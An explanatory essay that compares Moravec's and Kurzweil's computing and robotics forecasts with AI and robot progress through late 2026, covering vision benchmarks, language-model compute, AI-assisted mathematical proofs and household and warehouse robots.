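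Models improved quickly on *BabyVision* during the year. Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, reports that its Qwen3.8-27B model, released in August, scores 65.7 percent. The model scores 85.6 percent in a setting labelled "With CI", which presumably lets it use a code interpreter to run programs on the image. That is still below the adults' score, but it is a large gain for a model small enough to run on a good home computer.

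### Would more running compute help?

Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and needs about 54 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning on complex tasks, which would take about 1.4 × 10^16 operations. The children who took the short version of *BabyVision* had 45 minutes for 20 questions, or 135 seconds per question. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a child's brain would also perform about 1.4 × 10^16 operations in that time. Most of the model's answers are probably much shorter than the limit, so it usually uses less computing per question than Moravec's estimate implies for a child.

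Evidence is mixed on whether models see badly because they spend too little computing on vision. Rasheed and colleagues found that longer reasoning brought Astra up to the level of specialised systems on a few tasks, including three-dimensional object detection. On others, it cost up to 13 times as much for a small gain. Zhang and colleagues tried every reasoning setting the models offered, and the gap between models and people barely narrowed. Letting models write and run image-processing code helped more, raising scores to between 24.7 and 50.6 percent, but the programs often failed on realistic images, and the models often did not detect these failures.

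The strongest evidence against the idea comes from two versions of Qwen's model. Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9 percent on *BabyVision* without a code interpreter, and its successor scored 65.7 percent. Both have 27 billion parameters, so they use about the same computing per token. The newer model may write longer answers, but much of the improvement almost certainly comes from better training. Moravec's estimate covers only the computing needed to run a system, so it does not account for gains from better training.

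People may also need less computing for these tasks than a brute-force approach would suggest. Human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and the brain chooses where to point them. Zhang and colleagues cite an older argument in computer vision that this saves computation, because an observer who can look again does not have to analyse the whole scene in detail at once. If so, models that learned to look selectively could improve without a faster computer.

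### How the choice of task changes the verdict

The retina estimate puts the computing needed for the human visual cortex at 10 million MIPS. A $1,000 graphics card reached that speed in 2018, even counting only 32-bit arithmetic. Whether machines have reached human-level sight depends on the task used to define it. They matched people at labelling photographs in 2015, three years before the hardware was available at that price. By September 2026, leading models had also matched people at reading text and judging where things are in a flat picture. The models tested in mid-2026, eight years after the hardware became affordable, still fell short of people at counting objects reliably and following a rope through a tangle.

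Robots need other visual skills too, because they use sight to guide their hands and bodies while everything in view is moving. Moravec cared most about these skills, and he gave machines until about 2040 to match people at them. The failures on counting and tracing in 2026 are therefore consistent with his schedule, but they contradict the simpler idea that a computer with the power of the visual cortex will soon see as well as a person.

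## How much computing do language and reasoning need?

A good language model can hold a conversation at human speaking speed with about 1/480 of the computing power that Moravec estimated for the brain. Training that model took about 30 times as many operations as a brain with Moravec's estimated power would perform in 30 years. His estimate therefore looks much too high for running the model, but much too low for training it.

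### Conversation at speaking speed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every parameter it uses for that token costs about two operations:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count toward the computing needed. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It needs about 64 billion operations per token.

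People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute, and an English word averages about 1.3 tokens. At that pace, Kimi K2 generates 3.25 tokens a second, which takes 2.1 × 10^11 operations a second, or 1/480 of Moravec's 10^14. Reading the other person's words takes about as much computing per token, so the figure applies to both sides of a conversation.

The comparison is a little unfair because the brain also handles vision, movement and keeping the body alive. But even if only a tenth of the brain dealt with language and reasoning, Kimi K2 would still use about 1/50 of that tenth's computing power.

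Smaller models need much less computing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, has 3.6 billion active parameters and can produce text at the speed of speech with about 23,000 million operations a second. A good home computer of about 2012 could probably have run it, so here too the hardware existed long before the program.

The companies that make the strongest closed models do not publish the models' sizes. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed, revising an earlier guess downward, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. If this guess is right, such a model produces words at speaking speed with 1/34 of the computing power Moravec estimated.

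Kimi K2 comes closer to his figures in memory than in speed. Its parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up about 500 gigabytes, or 1/200 of the 100 terabytes he allowed for the brain. That much desktop memory would have cost about $1,500 in mid-2025 and over $5,000 in early 2026, so memory is the obstacle to running a model of this size on a $2,000 home computer.

### Long reasoning and many attempts

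Models now usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, and a developer can run many attempts at once and keep the best result. Moonshot's reasoning version of Kimi K2, released in November 2025, is the same size as the original. If it writes 50 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, a problem that needs 50,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes.

| Use of Kimi K2 | Tokens per second | Operations per second | Compared with 10^14 |
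|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation at speaking speed | 3.25 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1/480 |
| One attempt at a problem | 50 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 1/31 |
| 1,000 attempts at once | 50,000 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 32 times as much |

The last two rows are too low because the rule of two operations per parameter omits attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Its computation is negligible in a short chat but grows with the length of the text. For 50,000 tokens in Kimi K2's design, including attention multiplies the total by two to four, depending on how the software does the calculation. A single attempt then uses up to about 1/7 of Moravec's estimate.

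One copy of the model therefore stays below Moravec's estimate even when it reasons at length, while a thousand copies easily exceed it. The estimate was for the computer inside one robot, so the single copy is the fairer comparison. But a thousand attempts can solve problems that one attempt cannot, and the computing needed to solve such a problem includes all of the attempts.

### Training and a human lifetime

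Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. At 10^14 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in that time.

Training costs more per token than running. For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction, at two operations per parameter, and the training program then spends about four more working out how to adjust that parameter:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

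Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3 × 10^24 operations. The table compares this with other developers' published figures.

| Model | Training operations | 30-year lifetimes at Moravec's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 3 × 10^24 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 400 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | under 10^26 | under 1,000 |

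The last row comes from Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released during the year, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Nesov pointed out that the largest models may have used more.

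The figure also covers only the training run that produced each model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits the modest totals to better algorithms but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments and producing artificial training data use so much of it. The table excludes those operations and anything that evolution contributed to the brain before birth.

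At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a human brain performs 10^24 operations in a lifetime. By that measure, training GPT-3 took less than one lifetime of computing, training Kimi K2 took three, and a training run of 10^26 operations equals a hundred.

The model needs so little computing to run and so much to train because it learns from far more text than any person hears or reads. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years. Kimi K2's training text held about 12 trillion words, or 36,000 times as many. Training used about 2.5 × 10^11 operations per word. Moravec's estimate implies that the brain performs about 3 × 10^14 operations for each word it hears or reads, 1,200 times as many, though it uses most of them for other things. Dividing 36,000 by 1,200 gives the 30 lifetimes in the table.

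Developers can also trade training compute for running compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how a model's prediction error falls predictably as its size, training text and training compute grow, and how a developer with a fixed budget must divide it between a larger model and more text. A company that expects millions of users will often choose a smaller model and train it for longer, because each user then costs less to serve. So neither amount is a fixed requirement for language, and a finished model's running compute partly reflects what its developer was willing to spend on training.

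### Which comparison did the forecasts intend?

Moravec meant the computing power needed to run an AI, and by that standard he overestimated what conversation needs by a factor of several hundred, or a few dozen if Nesov's guess is right.

His rough allowance for training holds up surprisingly well. One of his factory supercomputers, 1,000 times as fast as a robot's computer that matches the brain, would perform 10^17 operations a second. It would train GPT-3 in five weeks and Kimi K2 in about a year, no longer than some programs of the 1990s took. A model that needed 10^26 operations would take the same supercomputer 32 years, so developers use far larger machines.

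Nobody in the 1990s based a date on the lifetime comparison. It is appealing because a brain learns while it works and so does not separate the two kinds of computing, but it would have given a poor date. GPT-3's training passed the 30-year total in 2020. The model wrote fluent paragraphs, but its longer texts became incoherent and it often got multiplication wrong. GPT-3 also needs 350 billion operations per token, more than five times as many as Kimi K2, which is a much better model. An observer in 2020 could not have told how well GPT-3 reasoned from either its running compute or its training compute.

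### The Robbins proof

Moravec's example of machine reasoning was a proof from 1996. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether three short equations are enough to derive all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is:

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

Moravec reported that EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and settled a question that had been open for sixty years. EQP substituted equations into one another, simplified the results and kept the useful ones until it reached an equation that mathematicians already knew was enough to settle the question. Mathematicians who studied the proof said it seemed creative, much as Kasparov had said of Deep Blue's play.

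Five weeks at 50 MIPS is about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. William McCune, who wrote the program, said the successful search took about eight days, so the five weeks probably include failed runs. Even the five-week total is only as much computing as the human brain does in a second and a half, by Moravec's estimate.

Taken alone, the Robbins proof supports McCarthy, who thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level reasoning. But EQP could only manipulate equations, and people had to choose the problem and put it in the right form. A language model that can read a problem in ordinary English and try several approaches needs far more computing. With 1.5 × 10^14 operations, Kimi K2 would write about 1,800 words. It would take 21 minutes per token on EQP's computer, even if that computer had enough memory.

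### What AI had proved by late 2026

Williams writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that a language model first solved a fairly famous open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to a question Paul Erdős had asked about distances between points in the plane. Two much larger results followed within six months.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the first of them on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. An internal OpenAI system proved that such a flow can break down in finite time. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer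 check every step.

The second was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, written with Anthropic's Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

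*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of Alpöge's work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort with Claude, whereas most of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October took a single prompt each. The Riemann proof therefore shows less about what a model can do alone.

OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the announcement as "not without controversy." Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with the help of AI, and OpenAI started after hearing rumours of a solution. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products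 had helped to improve its models. Even if it had not, the agents had the advantage of starting when their developers had reason to think that a solution was within reach.

### How much computing did the proofs take?

According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens to reach the Navier–Stokes proof. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, Willison priced the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they attempted at $15 million. The Navier–Stokes share would be roughly $6.5 million.

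OpenAI has not given the size of the model. If it has as many active parameters as Kimi K2, the 130 billion tokens took 8 × 10^21 operations. If it has Nesov's figure of 450 billion, they took 1.2 × 10^23. A brain, by Moravec's estimate, would need between 2.6 and 37 years for that many operations. The agents took under four days, so they computed as fast as 260 to 3,700 such brains. The real total is probably higher, because these figures leave out the computing used for attention and for processing the text that the agents read.

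In 1996, five weeks of computing settled the Robbins question. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least 50 million times as many operations, and perhaps several hundred million times as many. Even the high estimate is about a thousandth of 10^26 operations, so solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics can take far less computing than training a large model.

The length of the Riemann hypothesis proof gives a lower limit on the computing used to produce it. The proof has seventeen million lines at about 12 tokens each, or 200 million tokens. A model the size of Kimi K2 would need 1.3 × 10^19 operations to write them out once, equivalent to a day and a half of computing at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. Alpöge and Claude must have used far more over months of drafts and failed ideas.

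Some of the improvement that made these proofs possible came without better text prediction. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. 机器之心 gives figures from Kaplan's post for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their prediction errors after the first stage are almost identical, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three, with an error of 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Some of the lead held by o1 and o3 comes from extra computing when they run, because they write out long reasoning before answering.

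The speed of this progress surprised people who follow the field closely. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of 2026.

### What did the forecasters expect of conversation?

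In 1998 Moravec expected machines to "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" by about 2048, and only after they had caught up with people in everything else. On technical and factual subjects, AI models reached that level more than twenty years early. Few people could discuss number theory, tax law and Portuguese grammar as well as the leading models of 2026 can.

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to score because he gave more dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected people to dictate most text in 2009 and to deal with computers mainly through speech and gestures in 2019. Both forecasts failed, since people kept typing and tapping on screens. For 2019, he also expected reports of computers passing the Turing test under conditions that experts would not accept. Several publicity events of the 2010s fit that description fairly well.

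His forecast for 2029, that computers would routinely pass versions of the test, has done much better. In early 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character, but only 36 percent without that instruction.

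Kurzweil has accepted a harder version of the test than the five-minute one. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must also rank as at least as human as most of its human rivals. The five-minute result fulfils the forecast as he worded it in 1999 but does not win him the bet.

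This did not require his hardware forecast to come true, because Kimi K2 uses 2.1 × 10^11 operations a second, about 1/95,000 of the speed he thought a brain had.

### Abilities that remain weak

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects studies of language models failing at things most people find easy. When a text updates the same piece of information several times, the older values interfere with models' recall of the latest one much more than with people's. Models often keep to a familiar pattern after a task's rules change, and they have trouble working out an abstract rule from a few examples.

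Social reasoning is unreliable too. GPT-4 struggled with questions that young children can answer, such as what someone will expect to find in a mislabelled box. Later models solve the standard versions but often fail after small changes in wording. They can also give contradictory moral judgements when someone rephrases a question or asks it in another language.

Many of these studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 make the same mistakes. Williams speculates that a model able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can check a proof but has no comparable way to check a seating plan, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to training.

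Faster computers alone probably would not fix these weaknesses. Song and colleagues report that writing out reasoning step by step, which uses more computing when the model runs, helps somewhat. But the studies they cite trace many of the failures to how attention spreads over a complicated text and to training that rewards predicting the next word. Some also point to learning from text alone, without a body or experience of acting in the world.

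## How do today's robots compare with Moravec's schedule?

Moravec expected human-sized robots to be doing almost any simple chore by 2010. At the end of 2026, no such robot is in ordinary use. He expected two specialised machines to come first, the self-emptying robot vacuum and the self-navigating warehouse vehicle. Both are now common, but they arrived years later than he predicted. The last two stages of his schedule, robots with the abilities of monkeys and then of humans, are due around 2030 and 2040.

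### The four generations

The 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* describes four generations of "universal robots". Like a personal computer, a universal robot would run whatever program its owner loaded, but it would do physical work instead of processing information. In the article, Moravec dated only the lizard-like and human-like generations. The dates for the two in between come from the preface to *Robot*, where he gave each generation a decade.

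| Animal | Date | MIPS | Promised abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | 5,000 | Vacuum, dust, deliver packages, take out rubbish; cope only with situations its programmers foresaw |
| Mouse | about 2020 | 100,000 | Learn on the job from rewards and penalties |
| Monkey | about 2030 | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation; learn by imitation |
| Human | 2040 | 100 million | Abstract, generalise and reason; outperform people at any work, physical or intellectual |

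The clearest example of how the generations would differ comes from an earlier essay, *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), which imagines a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen. A lizard-level robot would keep banging it until the owner moved the robot or the manufacturer fixed the program. A mouse-level robot would have several ways to do each step, and a "pain" signal after each collision would make it less likely to repeat the way it had just used, so it would gradually switch to its other hand. A monkey-level robot would cook the meal many times in simulation and learn about the cabinet before touching it. A human-level robot would add a reasoning program that could use the locations of the knife and the cup from the simulation.

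The MIPS figures come from brain weight. A hundred million MIPS for a 1,500-gram human brain is about 67,000 MIPS per gram, so 5 million MIPS corresponds to 75 grams, a little less than the weight of a rhesus monkey's brain. The mouse figure fits badly, because 100,000 MIPS corresponds to 1.5 grams, while a mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams and a rat's is closer to 1.5.

The computing power in Moravec's schedule rises 20,000-fold in the thirty years from lizard level to human level, doubling about every two years. He assumed that computers would double in power every year, which would have brought the 1,000-MIPS desktop machines of 1999 to mouse level by about 2006 and monkey level by about 2011. His schedule therefore left developers well over a decade to turn monkey-level hardware into a monkey-level robot.

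Moravec doubted that the steps in his schedule would be evenly spaced. By his count, evolution took 300 million years to get from tiny, insect-like ancestors to something like a lizard, then 150 million to reach a mouse, 70 million to reach a monkey and 50 million to reach a human. If engineering difficulty follows the same pattern, the lizard stage will take the longest and each later stage will be faster. He concluded that his time scale was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

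### How the dates moved

Moravec published the schedule several times, with different dates and different amounts of computing power. The table gives the main versions, with MIPS in brackets.

| Version | Lizard | Mouse | Monkey | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 essay | 2000–2010 (1,000) | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 2030–2040 |
| 1998–99 book and article | 2010 (5,000) | about 2020 (100,000) | about 2030 (5 million) | 2040 (100 million) |
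| 2003 article | 2020 (10,000) | about 2033 (300,000) | about 2043 (10 million) | about 2053 (300 million) |
| 2008 update of the 1999 article | 2010 (20,000) | no date (100,000) | no date (5 million) | 2040 (100 million) |

The first sign of a delay is in *Robots* (Moravec 2000), a talk from October 2000. Its abstract puts home vacuums around 2005 and universal robots "sometime after 2010", but its slides give 2010 and 2020. Moravec's undated variant of the talk adds a robot with arms, about as skilled as a frog, in 2015. Two months after the October talk, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec 2000) again gave 2010 for the lizard-level robot.

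*Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) dates the lizard-level robot ten years later than the book had five years earlier, and the human-level robot thirteen years later. The 2008 version returns to the old dates, probably in left-over text. Those dates would have left two years to produce a general-purpose household robot. The 2008 version also repeats the 1999 count of 10,000 commercial mobile robots worldwide, though Moravec had given a figure of about 100,000 self-guided industrial vehicles in 2003.

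Moravec's promises changed less than his dates, but they did become more modest. The 1991 robot was supposed to climb stairs, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, all on 1,000 MIPS. By the time of the book, Moravec (1998), in *Universal robot extending itself*, had in mind a robot with a wheelbase for flat floors and arms and cameras that moved up and down a central post. It would need a lift, a ramp or a special carrier cart to change floors. He had not given up on legs entirely, and in *P2 in front of stairs*, Moravec (1998) called Honda's walking robot P2 "an embryonic universal robot".

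It seems fairest to score the 1998–99 dates, since Moravec published those in a book, and to give the 2003 dates beside them.

| Prediction | Due | 2003 revision | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory vehicles that navigate without special markers | about 2000 | about 2004 | Arrived between 2003 and 2007 |
| Home vacuum that maps, recharges and empties itself | 2005 | by about 2013 | Arrived in 2018 |
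| Lizard-level universal robot | 2010 | 2020 | Has not arrived |
| Mouse-level universal robot | about 2020 | about 2033 | Has not arrived; overdue only by the original date |
| Monkey-level universal robot | about 2030 | about 2043 | Not yet due |
| Human-level universal robot | 2040 | about 2053 | Not yet due |

### Robot vacuums

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (Moravec, 1998) describes Moravec's design for a home robot vacuum called Dustbot. It would have three tiny cameras on each of its four sides and a 1,000-MIPS computer. About once a second, it would measure the distance to several thousand points and add them to a three-dimensional map of the home. It would empty its dust at a docking station, and an optional arm would let it plug itself into a wall socket when its batteries ran low. Moravec thought it would stay out of trouble for years at a stretch.

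iRobot's Roomba went on sale in 2002, well before the deadline, for about $200. It had no map. In the 2008 update, Moravec called it a "simple beast" that moved randomly, sensed only the obstacles next to it and could get trapped in clutter. iRobot's first vacuum that both mapped the home with a camera and emptied itself into a dock was the i7+ of 2018, which cost $949. Moravec had forecast a price of about $1,000, so he was right about the price and thirteen years early on the date. The i7+ used a flat map and had no arm for wall sockets.

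The market turned out as large as Moravec hoped in 2000, when he expected a hundred million potential customers. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, the roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks reports that one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The market-research firm IDC counted 20.6 million robot vacuums shipped by all makers in 2024 alone, including some of iRobot's. Total sales have almost certainly passed 100 million, though many of those machines are now in landfill. Sales figures also don't measure how often owners have to free a vacuum from a cable or a sock, which Dustbot's owners were never supposed to have to do.

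### Warehouse vehicles

Moravec planned to earn money from robots in factories before moving into homes. His first product was to be a "navigation head" the size of a basketball, which would turn existing carts, floor cleaners and forklift trucks into robots. Customers had tried earlier robots and sent them back when, after a perfect month, the machines got stuck in corners, wandered off or rolled over someone's foot. *Progress in Robotics* (Case 2000), a review of the book, mentions one that was taken out of service after a month because it went down a staircase in a marked "no robot zone". Moravec concluded from such cases that a robot had to run for six months before its first serious problem if customers were to tolerate the failure.

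Other companies built self-navigating vehicles before Moravec's company, Seegrid, by using laser scanners. By 2003 the Swiss company Swisslog had a vehicle that followed a route defined by the outlines of the walls. Seegrid hoped to sell a self-navigating cart in about 2004 and had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007. A worker walked the robot through its route once, and it then repeated the route using four wide-angle stereo cameras and about 5,000 MIPS. Moravec had assigned that much computing power to a lizard-level robot that would do almost any simple chore, but in practice it was enough for a robot to pull a cart along a route someone had already shown it.

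Amazon's robot fleet, the largest today, mostly uses a navigation method that Moravec considered a dead end. The company announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Most are low carts that carry shelves around areas closed to people and find their way by reading coded stickers on the floor. Moravec had dismissed robots that depend on prepared buildings because preparation is expensive and the routes are hard to change. But a company that builds its own warehouses can design them around the robots, and Amazon evidently found that cheaper than giving each cart good spatial perception.

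Newer vehicles do move freely among workers. Brooks says that Robust AI, another company he founded, has robots in warehouses and factories across North America that need no remote operators. Workers can redirect one, he says, by grabbing its handlebar. He gives no numbers, and he is describing his own company's product.

### Driverless taxis

Moravec's robot schedule has no date for driverless taxis, but they help to show what robot navigation can now do because they are the most demanding robots in routine public use. Moravec's own point of comparison was Navlab V, which crossed the United States in 1995 with a 25-MIPS laptop. The program steered for more than 95 percent of the journey according to Moravec, and more than 98 percent according to Case, while people worked the accelerator and brakes.

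Alphabet's Waymo now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. It had service in five major US cities in 2025, and Brooks believed it would reach its target of ten in 2026. A software recall in December 2025 covered about 3,000 cars, roughly Waymo's whole fleet at the time. Its main US competitor, Zoox, is much smaller. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and its cars contributed to hours of gridlock in San Francisco on the Fourth of July.

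Brooks doubts that such cars should be called driverless. Passengers can report problems to customer agents, other remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo responds that its remote staff advise the car but do not steer it. That distinction seems more important, because a car that occasionally needs help still does nearly all of the driving. Moravec's standard here was also low, because he expected lizard-level robots to fail in any situation their programmers hadn't anticipated.

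Brooks also benefits from strict definitions when he scores his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and he still lists that prediction as open. Waymo's passengers already choose their own start and destination within its service areas, so on an ordinary reading the prediction has failed.

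### Robots for household chores

Moravec's schedule is least accurate for household robots. Robots now vacuum floors, cut grass, and carry meals and linen around restaurants and hospitals, but each is built for one job. Moravec's lizard-level robot was a single machine that could do all of these jobs and also dust, pick up clutter, open doors and take out the rubbish. No widely sold robot comes close to that range.

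Brooks reviewed several of these abilities in mid-2026. In 2018 he had predicted that it would be 2026 at the earliest before a laboratory demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He knew of no such demonstration, and thought his dates for a product, 2030 for an expensive one and 2035 for an affordable one, might be too early. He had also predicted that robots would not carry packages from a van to inside a front door before 2028, and had seen no plausible demonstration of that. The food-delivery robots on city pavements need one person to load them, another to unload them and a third on standby remotely. He had found no robot that could reliably do even one of the tasks in physical care of the elderly, such as helping them wash or get out of bed.

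Brooks calls many videos from humanoid-robot companies "humanoid theater", filmed on tidy sets with wide walkways and no people around. He has sold more home robots than almost anyone, so his views on real homes are worth hearing, but he also sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for some customers.

Some roboticists have shown more than Brooks allows. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a two-armed robot on wheels that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company ran the test itself and included no stairs, so the demonstration does not meet Brooks's standard. But it suggests that robots can handle objects in an unfamiliar room, which is a large part of what Moravec wanted from his lizard-level robots.

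Companies have also begun selling humanoids to households. 1X started taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot in October 2025. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried one that month, a human operator controlled it remotely for every task, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. NEO may have improved in the year since. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, many of them for research, entertainment and factory trials. Even if all of them had gone to households, robot vacuums would have outsold them by well over a thousand to one.

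### Recent trials

The best recent result on real hardware is Google DeepMind's November 2026 report, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept that the developer ran and reported itself, but it is still significant because a robot has much less room for error on a working production line than in a staged demonstration.

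A 96 percent success rate is far from routine operation by Moravec's six-month rule. A robot that handles one part a minute for eight hours a day, five days a week, handles about 62,000 parts in six months. At 96 percent it would fail with about 2,500 of them, or one every 25 minutes. The comparison is a little harsh, since a robot that drops a part can often pick it up again, and Moravec counted only failures serious enough to stop the machine. But if even one failure in a hundred needed human help, someone would have to step in about once a week.

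Tests by outsiders give lower scores, on different tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With only 100 episodes, its true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The simulated robot also had no worn motors or slippery plates. Even so, it is remarkable that a general language model can control a body at all, and Moravec did not expect reasoning programs to be joined to robots until the human-level generation.

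Household tasks were harder still in the BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford researchers organised in 2025. Entrants' programs had to make a simulated two-armed robot do 50 long chores, after training on 10,000 demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely. The winning program scored 26 percent, including partial credit for chores it left unfinished. That result is a year old and programs have probably improved, but a robot would have to score far higher before people would trust it to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

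Dexterity is the least settled part of the comparison, because developers mostly choose their own tests of it. Brooks predicts dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. In 1991, Moravec expected universal robots within about a decade, and pointed to a three-fingered hand at MIT that could already hold bolts and eggs and manipulate a string.

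### Learning and rehearsal

Moravec's schedule put the mouse-level robot around 2020, but no robot on general sale fits his description. He imagined a machine that would keep learning in its owner's home, finding out over a few months which cupboard door sticks. Robot vacuums remember a floor plan and where the furniture is, but they don't use rewards and penalties to learn better ways of cleaning.

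The learning method arrived on time. Developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train robots to walk and handle objects, with positive and negative signals much like those Moravec described. They usually do this training before the robots leave the factory, and every customer's robot gets the same finished program. In that respect, today's robots are still like his lizard-level robots, which could not adapt to changing circumstances.

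Moravec did not expect robots to rehearse in simulation until the monkey-level robots of about 2030, but this came early. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn a block to a chosen position, then showed that it could do the same with a real block. Many developers of walking robots now train them this way. However, Moravec's monkey-level robot was supposed to build a simulation of its own surroundings, including the people in them, and practise there before each new job. He gave the example of a robot that could explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner liked candlelit dinners. A current language model could easily give that explanation, but the robot that can lay the table does not exist yet. The original schedule allows about three more years for it.

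### Computing power and robot generations

By Moravec's 1999 estimate, robots have had enough computing power for the lizard generation since before it was due. According to Moravec, a $1,099 laptop ran at about 10,000 MIPS in 2008, twice the 5,000 he had thought necessary in 1999. By then he had raised that requirement to 20,000 MIPS, and his figure for just getting around unfamiliar places from 1,000 MIPS to 10,000. Many of today's mapping vacuums use four-core processors like those in cheap phones, equivalent to roughly 5,000 to 10,000 MIPS, which meets his 1999 requirement for the lizard generation.

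Whether robots have kept to Moravec's schedule for the later generations depends on what counts as an instruction. If arithmetic operations count, NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier did about 1.4 trillion a second at 32 bits in 2018, which is 14 times the mouse's figure and two years before the mouse generation was due. Its successors Orin, on sale since 2022, and Thor, on sale since 2025, both exceed the monkey's figure at 32 bits and the human's at 8 bits. If only ordinary processor instructions count, Thor's 14 cores run at perhaps 70,000 to 150,000 MIPS, which is roughly the mouse's figure, about five years late.

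By the first count, the best-equipped robots of 2026 have the computing power Moravec assigned to 2040 but cannot yet do the chores he assigned to 2010. In the 1999 article, Moravec wrote that if his basic assumption were wrong, researchers would someday find some animal or human skills that robots could not master even with the computing power of a whole brain. They would then have to look for some ability that brains have and computers lack.

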